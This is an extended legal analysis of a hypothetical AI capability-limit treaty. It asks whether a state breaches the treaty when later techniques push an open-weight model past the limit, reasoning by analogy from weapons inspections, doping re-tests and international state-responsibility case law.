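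State A could argue that its position is better than Iraq's because M, as released, needs the equivalent of a booster stage. It could add that the monitoring plan dealt with modification separately. According to UNMOVIC, the plan prohibited missiles *capable* of ranges above 150 kilometres but required Iraq to *declare* missiles designed for, or "capable of being modified for", use against ground targets at ranges above 50 kilometres. This suggests that whoever drafted the plan did not think "capable" covered every later modification. The invented treaty has only the word "able" and no separate provision on modification.

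The complaining party can reply that inspectors could safely disregard a booster that did not exist because they could watch Iraq's factories and step in if it started to build one. After an open-weight release, nobody can watch what users build around M, and one person's scaffold can spread to everyone else within a day. A limit that ignores likely additions would therefore protect people much less in M's case than in Iraq's. This is a strong argument about the treaty's purpose, though it works better for additions that people could foresee in 2028 than for those they could not.

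The inspectors also had an easier legal task. The rules prohibited *having* such missiles, and Iraq still had them, so Blix could order their destruction without deciding when Iraq had first broken the rules or what its engineers had known. The invented treaty instead prohibits permitting a *release*. The Al Samoud 2 case therefore gives a complaining party a precedent for acting on a new assessment, but not for finding that State A was in breach fifteen months earlier.

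### Old samples and new chemistry

Weapons inspectors in Iraq learned to be wary of negative results when testing for biological weapons. In September 1991 they took samples at Al Hakam, which Iraq described as a civilian facility, and a laboratory found no biological agents in them. Four years later Iraq admitted that it had made such agents there. UNMOVIC concluded that a negative result can mislead inspectors and help the state they are inspecting, and it recommended keeping samples until more sensitive methods exist. The case is relevant here because M's official score of 31 was also a negative result.

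The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored athletes' samples from the Games since 2004 so that it can retest them when new methods appear, the Taipei Times (2015) reported.

The anti-doping limit for most banned substances is zero, so any amount of an artificial steroid in a sample is a violation. Herman Ram, the director of the Dutch anti-doping authority, explained in The Analytical Scientist's *A decade of doping and analytical advances* that authorities set thresholds only for substances that the body produces or that occur in small quantities in our surroundings.

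Laboratories carried out about 5,000 tests at the 2012 London Games. An athlete who had stopped taking a steroid early enough could pass, because the traces the laboratories looked for had disappeared. The body breaks a steroid down into compounds called metabolites, and chemists later identified some that remain in urine much longer. The long-term metabolite test looks for these.

Laboratories later re-analysed 2,727 of the London samples. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program London 2012* (2022) reports 73 violations, mostly for steroids detected by the long-term metabolite test, which was not available in 2012. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second number is larger because other athletes move up when a medallist loses a place.

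The first 500 or so re-analyses, several of them part of an investigation into organised doping in Russia, revealed 48 violations, while the roughly 2,200 that followed revealed 25. For Beijing in 2008, the Anti-Doping Database's *IOC sanctions eight athletes for failing anti-doping test* repeats IOC figures of 1,053 re-analysed samples and 59 sanctions by January 2017.

The International Testing Agency (2026) announced that re-analysis of samples from the 2016 Rio Games was nearly complete in January 2026 and had produced ten positive findings. One likely reason for the lower number is that laboratories already had the new steroid test in 2016. If so, the number of late findings depends mostly on how much methods improve after the first test. Methods for testing AI models can improve a great deal within a year.

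#### The list and the method

The IOC used a new laboratory method to retest samples from the London 2012 Games years later. Athletes who tested positive could still choose whether the Court of Arbitration for Sport or an IOC commission would hear their case, because the anti-doping rules of the London Games continued to apply, according to the IOC's *The International Olympic Committee reanalyses further London 2012 samples for banned substances*.

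Sports tribunals treat the list of banned substances differently from the detection method because athletes rely on the list to know what they may not take. If the authorities banned a substance in 2015 and then punished athletes whose samples from the 2012 London Olympics contained it, they would be enforcing a rule that did not exist when those athletes competed. Athletes don't need to know the detection method to follow the rules. An athlete who took a banned steroid in 2012 broke the rule at that moment, and had no legitimate claim to a test that would miss it.

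A complaining party could apply this to the stricter-test variant by treating the limit of 50 as the list and the test procedure as the method. The parties could then improve the procedure in 2029 and use it on a model from 2028. But a new test for an old steroid detects something the old rule already prohibited, while a procedure that counts help from a scaffold may measure something the old limit didn't cover.

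Better detection can make a zero limit stricter in practice. Suppose a sample contains five units of a steroid, and the smallest amount a laboratory can detect falls from ten units to one. The athlete passes the old test but fails the new one, though the legal limit was zero for both. Nobody has applied a new rule to the athlete, because the five units were in the sample from the beginning.

#### Strict liability and the ten-year limit

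The World Anti-Doping Code, which most sports follow, makes athletes strictly liable for what is in their bodies, so the authorities don't have to prove that an athlete meant to cheat or was careless. Someone who unknowingly takes a contaminated food supplement before a competition still loses the result, although proof that the athlete was not at fault can shorten or cancel the ban.

This is harsh, and its defenders mostly justify it on practical grounds. A urine test cannot show what an athlete knew, and almost anyone who tests positive could blame a supplement. Defenders also point out that the other competitors lost to somebody with a banned substance in their body, whatever the reason.

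The liability ends after a set period. The IOC stored the London samples for eight years and raised the period to ten after the Rio Games, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission gives ten years from the first analysis as the current limit for both storing samples and pursuing sanctions. *The trouble with Ostarine*, from the Sports Integrity Initiative, notes that re-analysis of the Beijing samples ended because the time limit had expired. A method invented after the deadline cannot be used to strip an athlete of a medal, however reliable it is. The invented treaty has no such deadline, so nothing in its text would stop a complaining party from testing M again in 2050.

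### Measuring a fact and adding to it

The Soviet yields and the steroid traces were physical facts that did not depend on later methods. A better seismic formula does not make a 1982 explosion smaller, and the long-term metabolite test does not add a steroid to the sample. In both cases, people could therefore use a new method and still be sure they were learning about the past.

M's weights are just as fixed, but M's score may depend on tools that did not exist on the day of release. Daley accepts that this happens, writing that using more computing to produce a model's answers can add "genuinely new capabilities" without new training. This is weak support for the combination view, because he is discussing whether limits on training will stay useful and doesn't defend the claim in detail.

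If a chemical turned a harmless compound in urine into a banned steroid, a laboratory using it would get a positive result from an innocent athlete's sample, and no tribunal should accept that result. State A would compare the 2029 scaffold to this chemical, and the complaining party would compare it to the metabolite test. As with the imaginary canal in Patagonia, the better comparison depends on how much the scaffold adds that was not already in the model.

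The Al Samoud 2 is closest to M because a missile's range is also an ability that varies with the conditions. But the panel did not need anything invented after the missile was built. The payloads, burn times and physics were all familiar, and 13 flights had already exceeded the range limit. This makes it a good precedent for the missed-technique variant and a weaker one for the base case.

The Soviet tests give State A another reason to be wary of rejecting all later evidence. Suppose reviewers find in 2030 that the scaffold's builders had seen 20 of the treaty's tasks, and correcting for this lowers M's score from 64 to 44. State A would want a court to accept the correction, even though it came two years after the release. It could not easily ask for that while arguing that only the measurements of March 2028 count.

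Re-testing is also much easier with models than with urine samples. The IOC (2017) explained that it has only a limited amount of each sample, so it usually waits for a new test before opening one. Model weights do not run out or decay, and anyone with a copy can test them as often as they like. A state that permits an open-weight release therefore gives every other party a permanent sample and cannot control when they analyse it.

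The largest legal difference is that athletes consent to the anti-doping rules, which provide for storage, re-analysis and strict liability, as a condition of competing. Those rules bind individuals under private agreements, and a court could not apply them to states just because the reasoning seems fair. Athletes also have far more control over what they swallow than State A has over what researchers will invent.

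State A accepted a limit in a treaty that does not mention re-testing, so a complaining party would have to show that State A's consent went further than the text. If every party had agreed to deposit a sealed copy of each model it cleared, for testing with later methods, State A would find it much harder to claim that it never expected a result like the one of June 2029.

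## Does it matter that nobody knew at the time?

Athletes accept strict liability when they enter a competition, but State A accepted no such rule for Model M. On 1 March 2028 its officials believed that M could solve 31 of the 100 tasks, and in the base case nobody could have shown that they were wrong.

Whether this ignorance helps State A depends on the obligation it took on, because the general law of state responsibility does not itself require fault. In its commentary, the International Law Commission sets no general rule on whether intention, knowledge or negligence is required, and no presumption either way. If the obligation does not require a particular state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters".

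Some obligations do require knowledge or intent. Killing members of a group is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group. Article 16 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes a state responsible for helping another state break the law only if the helping state knows the circumstances. Treaty drafters can therefore include a knowledge requirement if they want one.

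The general defences are of little help to State A. Under Article 23, force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. The scaffold of June 2029 may have been unforeseen, but State A could still have refused permission in March 2028. The defence also fails if the state assumed the risk, and a complaining party would argue that a state does so by promising to respect a limit that is hard to measure.

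Suppose, then, that the parties had written the same limit in one of three ways:

- *The plain ban.* A party shall not release a model able to solve 50 of the tasks.
- *The knowledge clause.* A party shall not knowingly release such a model.
- *The diligence clause.* A party shall take all appropriate measures to ensure that no such model is released.

The invented treaty is closest to the plain ban, except that it forbids a party to *permit* a release.

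### Whose release was it?

A private developer published M, so State A did not "release" it in the ordinary sense. Under the plain ban above, a complaining party would first have to show that the developer's conduct counts as State A's own.

The Articles on State Responsibility provide several ways to do this. The conduct of any state organ, such as a ministry, a court or a provincial government, counts as an act of the state (Article 4). So does the conduct of a private body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity (Article 5). If State A had authorised a private laboratory to approve models on its behalf, the laboratory's approval would be an act of State A. This would be true even if the laboratory had ignored its instructions (Article 7), for example by skipping a technique when State A had told it to try every published one.

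A company's conduct counts as the state's act if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or if the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11). Ordinary regulation is not direction or control. If State A's defence ministry had commissioned M and ordered its publication, the release would probably be State A's act.

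In its 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice distinguished the militants' attack in November 1979 from the occupation that followed. It did not treat the attack itself as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. It treated the occupation as Iran's act from the point when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it.

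M's developer was acting for itself, so State A is responsible only for its own conduct, including its approval of M and any failure to regulate the developer properly. The Court took the same approach in its July 2025 opinion on climate change, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025). Some states had argued that they could not be responsible for emissions by private companies. The Court replied that states have a duty to regulate those companies, and that a state which fails in this duty is responsible for its own failure, without any need to attribute the companies' conduct to it.

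Attributing an act to a state does not settle how strict the state's obligation is. In 2002 a committee reviewing an arbitral award on foreign investors' claims against Argentina criticised the tribunal for writing of "strict liability of attribution". In the committee's view, whether an act belongs to the state and whether the state must have been careless to be in breach are separate questions. M's release could be State A's own act and still be lawful under the knowledge clause.

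Under the rules on attribution, however, State A may count as knowing what any of its agencies knew, because international law treats the state as a unit. If State A's cyber agency had got M to 64 in February 2028 and told nobody, a court would probably not accept that State A was ignorant just because the ministry that approved M did not know. Knowledge held only by the developer would not count in this way, because the developer is not part of the state.

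For the rest of the analysis, "release" in all three clauses includes a release that State A permits.

### The plain ban

In the missed-technique case, State A was clearly in breach of the plain ban on 1 March 2028, because M was over the limit on both the weights view and the combination view. This holds even if State A's testers worked hard and honestly believed the score of 31.

In the base case, State A was in breach on the weights view but not on the combination view, and its ignorance does not change either answer.

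State A might argue that the ban is less strict than it looks, because "shall not permit" is a duty to prevent harm by private companies and so requires only reasonable efforts. It could cite the climate opinion, where the Court repeated its statement from *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) that a duty to prevent is a duty of conduct, because no state can be obliged to succeed whatever the circumstances.

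The complaining party would answer that State A did not have to control anybody. M could not lawfully be released without State A's permission, which it could always have refused. The climate opinion gives this argument some support. The Court treated the duty to prepare and communicate a national climate plan under the Paris Agreement as an obligation of result, but the duty to carry out the plan as one of conduct, plausibly because any government can write a plan, while a country's emissions also depend on what millions of people do.

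M's case falls between these two. State A controlled the permission as much as it would control a climate plan, but it could not look up M's full ability. It could be sure of complying only by refusing every capable model. Even so, the complaining party has the better reading of the text, since "able" describes the model and not its testers' efforts.

There is a reasonable argument for making State A bear this risk. Its government chose to allow the release, and its developer presumably benefited, while the states exposed to the model had no say. A strict rule also means those states don't have to prove what foreign officials knew. But even a government with the best testers in the world could be in breach under such a rule, and governments that foresee this may refuse to join the treaty.

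### The knowledge clause

If the treaty includes the word "knowingly", State A wins the base case on either view, because nobody in its government knew in March 2028 that M could solve 50 tasks, and evidence from 2029 cannot change that.

The missed-technique case depends on what counts as knowledge and how a complaining party can prove it. The main precedent is *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, and it refused to assume that Albania knew about them just because they were in its territory. But a state usually controls the evidence there, so the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court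 held that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn approaching ships.

A party complaining about M could use the same method. State A holds the testers' emails, reading lists and test records, and may refuse to release them. Suppose the technique appeared at a conference that State A's testers attended, and one of them praised it online the next day. A court could then infer that the testing office knew about it.

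That would still not prove that State A knew M was over the limit, because knowing about a technique is different from knowing what it does to a particular model. The inference would be strong if the testers had seen the technique raise three similar models by 30 tasks each, but weak if they had only read a summary.

*Corfu Channel* also concerned what Albania actually knew. "Must have known" is an inference about a fact, while "ought to have known" is a judgment about how a government should behave. An official can honestly be unaware of something any competent official would have found out. A court might stretch "knowingly" to cover officials who deliberately avoid finding out, but ordinary carelessness would be much harder to include.

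The knowledge clause is a poor way to write a capability limit because it gives a government a reason to test lightly. If the government has barely examined a model, it does not know that the model is over the limit. A developer that has got M to 64 in private likewise has a reason to keep this from the government, because State A can then truthfully deny that it knew.

### The diligence clause

The diligence clause removes much of that incentive. A state that promises to take all appropriate measures cannot defend itself just by showing that it did not know, because finding out may be one of those measures.

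The words "to ensure" may impose mainly a duty of due diligence. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, read similar words that way in a 2011 advisory opinion. A company can explore or mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsoring state must ensure that the company follows the rules. The Chamber held that the sponsor must have suitable laws and enforce them, but does not guarantee that the company will never break a rule.

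Sponsorship is closer to M's case than climate change is, because it involves one state backing one identifiable company. The Chamber added that due diligence varies with the danger and over time, and that new scientific or technological knowledge may make measures that are careful enough today inadequate later. The International Court of Justice adopted the same idea in its climate opinion.

Using a testing method that was respectable in 2026 may have been careless by March 2028 if better ones had become standard. But State A was not careless in 2028 merely because it didn't use a method that became standard in 2029. The new scaffold would raise the standard for the next model State A tests. Whether State A must also do something about M depends on its duties after discovery.

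#### When the duty begins

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, even if it has no proof that genocide will occur. Serbia had close ties to the Bosnian Serb forces that killed thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court held that Serbia's leaders must have been aware of a serious risk and had done nothing to prevent it, although it did not find that they knew a massacre would take place.

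Genocide is an extreme case, and its prohibition carries more weight than a limit of 50 tasks. The timing rule still makes sense for M, because a duty to prevent a release would be useless if it began only after someone had proved that the released model was over the limit.

The Court also held that a state breaches a duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility has the same rule for duties to prevent a given event. State A could therefore avoid responsibility under such a duty even if its testers spent only one afternoon on M and ignored a serious warning. If the court takes the combination view of the base case, no model over the limit was released on 1 March 2028, so the event never happened. A complaining party would then need to rely on a separate duty to test models properly. The climate opinion recognises that procedural duties,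 such as assessing risks beforehand, can exist alongside the duty to prevent harm, and that states can be held responsible for breaching them separately.

### Judging 2028 by what people knew in 2028

A ruling by the European Court of Human Rights about a primary school shows how hard it is for a court to ignore hindsight.

In 1973 the principal of a school in County Cork sexually assaulted nine-year-old Louise O'Keeffe about 20 times over roughly six months. A Catholic priest managed the school for the Church, while the state paid for it, set the curriculum and licensed the teachers. A parent had complained to the manager in 1971, but no complaint reached a state authority until 1995. In *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights decided whether Ireland should have protected her.

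The Irish government argued that awareness of child abuse was almost non-existent in 1973. It said that a court should not impose today's standards on that period (quoted in Judge Ziemele's separate opinion, reproduced by Lexploria). The Court agreed to assess Ireland's responsibility by the facts and standards of 1973 and to disregard what society had learned since.

Ireland still lost, by 11 votes to six, according to The Irish Times' *European court delivers clear and resounding vindication for O’Keeffe*. The Court accepted that the state neither knew nor ought to have known in 1973 that this teacher was a danger to this pupil. But it held that the state must have been aware of the wider risk of adults abusing children, because it had prosecuted such crimes at a significant rate for decades. As early as 1931, the police commissioner had reported an alarming number of them, using information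 from 800 police stations. Yet Ireland had let private managers run most primary schools, with no effective way for complaints to reach the state.

The same reasoning applies to State A. It could not have known in March 2028 about a scaffold that appeared in June 2029, or that M would be the model to reach 64. But researchers had been publishing large gains from unmodified models since at least 2025, so State A should have known that later techniques might push a released model well past its official score. The complaining party would say that this general risk was enough to require safeguards.

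State A has a good answer, though. Ireland lost because it had no effective safeguard. Its school inspectors checked the quality of teaching but were not instructed to look into how teachers treated children, and its guidance sent complaints to the private manager. State A had a testing system and used it, and M passed by 19 tasks. The Court also said that the duty to protect must not place an excessive burden on the authorities, and that not every risk requires them to act.

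State A's answer would be weaker if the developer were the only one required to receive reports of dangerous results. Suppose an outside researcher had told M's developer in February 2028 that M could solve 55 tasks, and no law required the developer to pass this on. That would closely resemble the Irish system, in which the private manager knew about the complaints and the state did not. The Court held that a state cannot escape its duties to schoolchildren by delegating them to private bodies.

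Whether the Court avoided hindsight is debatable. Some of its evidence came from historical research that a public inquiry commissioned decades later. That research described what Irish authorities had in their files before 1973, so it was evidence of what they knew then. But someone who already knows how common abuse was will spot the warnings in those files more easily than an official did at the time. Judge Charleton's partly dissenting opinion, also reproduced by Lexploria, described the case as a claim of negligence against Ireland.

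Stoyanova, in *Fault knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, argues that the Court's assessment of what a state ought to have known is partly a normative judgment. If she is right, a court deciding whether State A ought to have known about M will partly be deciding how much testing it is fair to demand, and evidence about what the testers knew cannot settle that question.

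The Court also rejected an argument about retroactivity. It had described a state's duty to protect people from private abuse more fully in judgments after 1973, but it considered this a clarification of existing law, which raises no question of retroactivity. A court in 2031 that explained for the first time what "appropriate measures" means could therefore apply its explanation to events in March 2028. State A might reply that a court can present almost any new standard as a clarification, and that this would defeat the promise to judge State A by the standards of the time.

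#### What the climate opinion left open

Climate change raises the problem of past ignorance on a much larger scale. More than half of the greenhouse gases that people had emitted by 2019 entered the atmosphere before 1990, according to figures the International Court of Justice cites. States disagreed about when their duties began. The Court noted that under general international law the answer may depend on when scientists understood the causes of climate change well enough. It declined to set a date because it was giving general advice, not judging particular states.

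When the Court listed these issues, it mentioned scientific understanding in connection with general international law, but for treaty duties it referred to entry into force and Article 28. This suggests that the state of knowledge might delay the start of an unwritten duty, but that a treaty limit binds State A from 1 January 2028 even if nobody yet knows how to measure a model's ability well. The state of knowledge would still affect what the treaty duty requires.

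The judges of the International Court of Justice adopted its advisory opinion on climate change unanimously but attached 12 separate opinions, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*. Völkerrechtsblog criticises the Court for treating climate change as a shared problem of the present rather than the result of a long and unequal history. It adds that Judges Sebutinde, Yusuf and Charlesworth made this point forcefully in their separate opinions.

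A capability treaty raises a similar concern on a smaller scale. If ignorance excuses a state, the states whose companies release models first, while testing is still poor, will escape responsibility most often. States that join later will face stricter standards and live with the models the first group released. This is an argument for the plain ban, or for a fund that pays for harm without proof of fault, but it does not show that a state was careless when it followed the best practice of its day.

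### What reasonable testing required in March 2028

These rulings make it fairly clear that, under the diligence clause, a court would ask what a competent government in State A's position would have done before 1 March 2028, and whether State A did it. The climate opinion requires a court to answer such questions objectively, so the testers' sincere belief that they had done enough would not settle the matter.

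#### Published techniques

Under the climate opinion, states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk, and should use readily available technology to deal with it. For State A, this means keeping up with published elicitation methods and trying the promising ones on M. A testing office fails to do this if it reuses its 2026 prompts in 2028 without checking what has changed.

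In the missed-technique case, this puts State A in a difficult position, but it does not automatically lose. Suppose 200 techniques were public in January 2028 and the testers had time for 20. A random selection would have had a 10 percent chance of including any particular technique. Everybody knows which technique mattered after the late finding, but a fair court would ask whether the testers chose their 20 sensibly, even if they missed that one.

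The case would then depend on the details. Leaving the technique out was probably careless if it had appeared in early January with working code and testers in other countries were using it within weeks, but probably not if it had appeared on the last day of January in an obscure report that tested it on one small model. In either case, State A could have checked for new techniques shortly before the release and postponed it if necessary. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight release, another check would have been worth a delay of two or three weeks.

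State A might also argue that the technique would have made no difference, because its testers would have used it badly and got M only to 45. In *O'Keeffe*, it was enough for the European Court of Human Rights that a reasonable measure had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, even without proof that the abuse would have stopped if the state had acted properly. If a court followed that approach, State A's argument would fail unless the technique had been very hard to use.

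#### Effort in proportion to the danger

The climate opinion measures risk by both the probability and the seriousness of the harm, and the required care increases with each. If the 100 tasks concern office work, a modest test may be enough. If they include breaking into hospital networks or designing pathogens, State A should have given its testers about as much time, computing power and expertise as a serious attacker would have.

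The testers did not need unlimited resources. A team with $5,000 can tell a government little about what a criminal group could do with $500,000, but no reasonable government would spend $500 million testing every model. If M's official test had allowed one attempt per task when users could easily afford 50, State A would have needed a good reason for the difference.

The climate opinion also ties a state's duty to its means. A state with a strong economy and expert institutions must do more than one without them, and a state that cannot obtain or use the relevant science might not be careless if it fails to act. State A has a developer capable of building M, so it would find it hard to argue that it lacked the means.

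Applying this allowance too generously would encourage developers to move to states with weak testing offices. The Seabed Disputes Chamber saw a similar danger with mining companies. It insisted that rich and poor sponsoring states should generally have the same duties, so that companies would not register in "sponsoring States of convenience". A state that cannot test a model can also ask another state to test it, or refuse permission.

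State A could point out that M had passed the official test the parties had agreed on. This is good evidence of care but may not be conclusive. In the climate opinion, the Court said that full compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state has substantially met its wider duties, but does not guarantee it. If State A's officials had reason to think that the official test missed important abilities, passing it would not satisfy a clause that requires *all* appropriate measures.

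Recommended practice outside the treaty may also count, because the Court accepts that non-binding standards and technical norms can help show what diligence requires. A complaining party could cite the 2026 framework from a Chinese safety organisation and an open-weight developer, which recommended that testers examine what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. A company's framework carries less weight than a standard adopted by governments, but State A would have to explain why it demanded less care than a developer had recommended two years earlier.

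#### A margin for improvement

Even careful testing gives only a lower bound, so a cautious government would want M's official score to be below 50 by a margin that depends on how much it expected later users to add.

Suppose State A had kept records of 40 earlier models, tested them again two years after release, and found that four could complete at least 19 more tasks than at release. On this evidence, M had about a 10 percent chance of reaching 50 tasks within two years. That chance might be acceptable for a model that could help with minor fraud, but not for one that could help to make a pathogen. State A would be in a much weaker position if it had never looked at how earlier models changed and had assumed that a margin of 19 tasks was enough.

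Whether State A needs this margin depends on the limit's wording. If "able" covers only techniques that exist on the day of release, later improvements cannot put M over the limit. State A would then need a margin only for methods that already existed but its testers had missed, including secret ones. If "able" also covers later techniques, expected improvement is part of the risk State A promised to guard against.

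In the base case, State A would probably not be in breach of the diligence clause if it had used the main published techniques, spent a sensible amount of effort and based its margin on evidence. This holds even if the ability was in M's weights from the start. Taking a one-in-ten risk does not breach a duty of care just because the unlikely outcome happened. It would be a breach if the potential harm was so serious that the risk was already too high in March 2028.

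### Does this make every release near the limit careless?

State A could object that this standard would have absurd results. Everybody knows that scores rise after release, so a government that permits a model anywhere near 50 can foresee that someone will eventually push it over the limit. If foreseeable harm is enough for carelessness, every such permission is careless. The parties agreed on a limit of 50, but in practice it would be 30 or 20, depending on how much a court expected future research to raise scores. A clause meant to be more lenient than the plain ban would become almost as strict.

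Foreseeing that models will generally improve is different from foreseeing that a particular model will go over the limit. Suppose records showed that 34 of 40 earlier models had gained at least five tasks in two years. A model with an official score of 45 would then have about an 85 percent chance of going over, and permitting its release would be careless. M, at 31, had about a 10 percent chance. The two releases can therefore be judged differently under the same standard, using only information available before either one.

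Engineers use safety margins in much the same way. A bridge that can hold 100 tonnes may have a sign limiting traffic to 60, and the sign doesn't change how strong the bridge is. If the parties wanted to keep models that can solve 50 tasks out of circulation, they had to expect governments to stop some models that scored below 50 on a test.

But the objection is partly right. Suppose State A permits 20 models a year, each with a 10 percent chance of going over the limit within two years. If the chances are independent, there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one will go over (1 − 0.9^20). They are probably not independent, since a single new scaffold could raise the capabilities of many models at once. State A can therefore take reasonable care with every model and still be fairly sure that its policy will put some over-limit models into circulation. A court might find the margin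 too small if it looked at the whole policy rather than only at M.

A margin that is enough for two years may also be too small for ten, and published weights last indefinitely. Nobody could have shown in March 2028 that by 2038 newer models would have made M harmless by comparison, or that defences would have caught up, though State A might argue either. Such arguments will sometimes turn out to be right, but for some dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, they may never be.

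These difficulties are much greater for open-weight releases than for hosted models. If M ran only on its developer's servers, State A could permit it with a smaller margin, keep testing it, and have it withdrawn when its score approached 50. With an open-weight release, State A has to take all its precautions before publication. A government could therefore reasonably require much stronger evidence to permit a model with a score of 45 as an open-weight release than as a hosted service.

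## Is a release a finished act or a continuing breach?

State A may be in breach in June 2029 even if it was careful on 1 March 2028. By June 2029 it knows what Model M can do, and if M runs on its developer's servers, people are still using it with State A's consent. Whether allowing that use can breach a treaty about *release* depends on whether a release ends when the model first becomes available or continues for as long as the model is available.

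The answer matters most on the combination view, because a complaining party then has to rely on something State A kept doing after the scaffold appeared. On the weights view, it determines how long the breach lasted and so affects how much State A has to repair.

### Article 14 on when a breach begins and ends

Under Article 14(1) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a breach by a completed act occurs when the state performs the act, "even if its effects continue". A torture victim may be in pain for life, but the breach ends when the torture ends. The International Law Commission adds in its commentary that a completed act need not be instantaneous. The release of M would therefore still be a completed act even if uploading its weights took a whole day.

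Under paragraph 2, a continuing act breaches an obligation for as long as the act goes on and conflicts with that obligation. The Commission's examples include detaining a foreign official, occupying an embassy, and keeping in force a law that conflicts with a treaty.

Under paragraph 3, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event does if the duty also covers the event's continuation. The Commission cites the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States and the breach lasted as long as the pollution. It adds that if a state promises to keep certain information from being published and fails, the breach may not be a continuing one, because publication may defeat the whole point of the promise.

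An open-weight release looks much more like published information than like smoke from a smelter. The smelter's owner can shut it down, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The comparison with published information is imperfect, though, because a secret is lost once a few people have read it, while weights are useful only to people who have a copy and the computers to run it. A release may therefore defeat the purpose of a capability limit gradually.

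### What made earlier breaches continue

In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour. France later agreed with New Zealand to keep two of the agents on Hao, a French island in the Pacific, for three years. They went back to Paris early, and France did not send them back to Hao. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal held that France was in continuous breach of the agreement while they remained in Paris. The duty applied on each day of the three years, so France broke it on each day the agents were elsewhere. The duty and the breach both ended when the three years were over, but France remained responsible for the breach up to then.

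The European Court of Human Rights usually cannot judge acts from before a state accepted its jurisdiction, so it has often had to decide whether an old seizure of property was a finished act or a continuing breach. In *Papamichalopoulos v. Greece* (1993), the authorities had taken land before Greece accepted the Court's jurisdiction, without formally expropriating it. The owners still had legal title, so the state interfered with their rights for as long as it kept the land from them.

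*Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996) was more contentious. The Turkish invasion of 1974 had cut the applicant off from her land in northern Cyprus, and Turkey accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in 1990. Turkey argued that she had lost the land in 1985 under the constitution of the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises. The Court gave that constitution no legal effect and held, with six judges dissenting, that she still owned the land and that Turkish troops were still keeping her off it.

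The Court decided *Malhous v. Czech Republic* (2000) the other way. The communist authorities had expropriated the applicant's father's farmland in 1949, and the Court treated taking away ownership as, in principle, an instantaneous act, so the applicant no longer had a right that the state could continue to violate. The applicant in *Blečić v. Croatia*, who had lost her tenancy before the Convention bound Croatia, failed for much the same reason.

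One rough test is whether the state could comply by stopping something or would have to undo something. Turkey could have stopped keeping Loizidou off her land. The Czech Republic would have had to reverse a transfer from 1949. Reversing a past act is a form of reparation, which a state must make only if the act was a breach. But the test depends on knowing who holds the right. If the Court had accepted the 1985 constitution, giving Loizidou her land back would also have counted as undoing something.

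#### A monopoly still in force

The Permanent Court of International Justice's 1938 judgment in *Phosphates in Morocco* (*Phosphates du Maroc*) seems to contradict this test. Morocco, then under French protection, had reserved its phosphates for the government by decrees of 1920. Italy complained that a 1925 decision of the Mines Department had deprived Italian nationals of their rights to some of the deposits. France had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1931, but only for disputes about later situations or facts.

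Italy therefore needed to show a wrong after 1931, and made three arguments. The first was that some later acts were unlawful in themselves. The second was that everything since 1920 formed one progressive wrong, completed only when Morocco's phosphate administration joined a cartel in 1933–34. The third was that the old acts had created an unlawful situation that still existed.

The Court rejected all three by eleven votes to one. The monopoly was still in force, but the Court would not consider it separately from the decrees that had created it. It also held that joining the cartel had not changed the monopoly's legality. The later refusal to give the Italians redress, it said, "merely results in allowing the unlawful act to subsist".

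State A could rely on that last point if a party accused it of failing to undo an open-weight release. If the release was a finished breach, doing nothing about it in 2029 is not a second breach of the same rule.

The judgment is less useful to State A if M is hosted. Morocco could have complied by ending its monopoly, and the Commission now lists keeping an incompatible law in force as a continuing breach. But the Permanent Court of International Justice was deciding which facts had given rise to the dispute, under a French declaration meant to keep old disputes out of court. It did not decide whether the monopoly was lawful.

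Riphagen (1986), who led the Commission's work on the subject, made a similar point in his *Seventh Report on State Responsibility*. He noted that the case depended on the declaration's wording, and that European human rights bodies had tended to accept jurisdiction over government acts that predated the Convention but still restricted somebody's freedom.

Riphagen doubted that the Commission could write clear general rules about time. In his view, every real act takes some time, so calling some acts instantaneous is a legal fiction. He also observed that similar general provisions in national law had seldom given courts much guidance. The Commission kept the rules but simplified them. Riphagen would have left more of the question to whoever writes the particular obligation, and Article 14 still depends heavily on how that obligation is worded.

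### The diversion of the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share in 1989. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted the river into a bypass canal. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water. Building the works was only preparation, because Czechoslovakia could have abandoned them at any point before the diversion.

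By the same reasoning, clearing M in February 2028 would not have been a breach before the developer published it on 1 March.

The Court's orders are also relevant to hosting. Slovakia, which had taken over the project when Czechoslovakia split up, had to compensate Hungary for damage caused both by starting the diversion and by keeping the scheme in service. A government that lets a developer launch M and then keep it running is in a comparable position if the treaty covers both launching and hosting.

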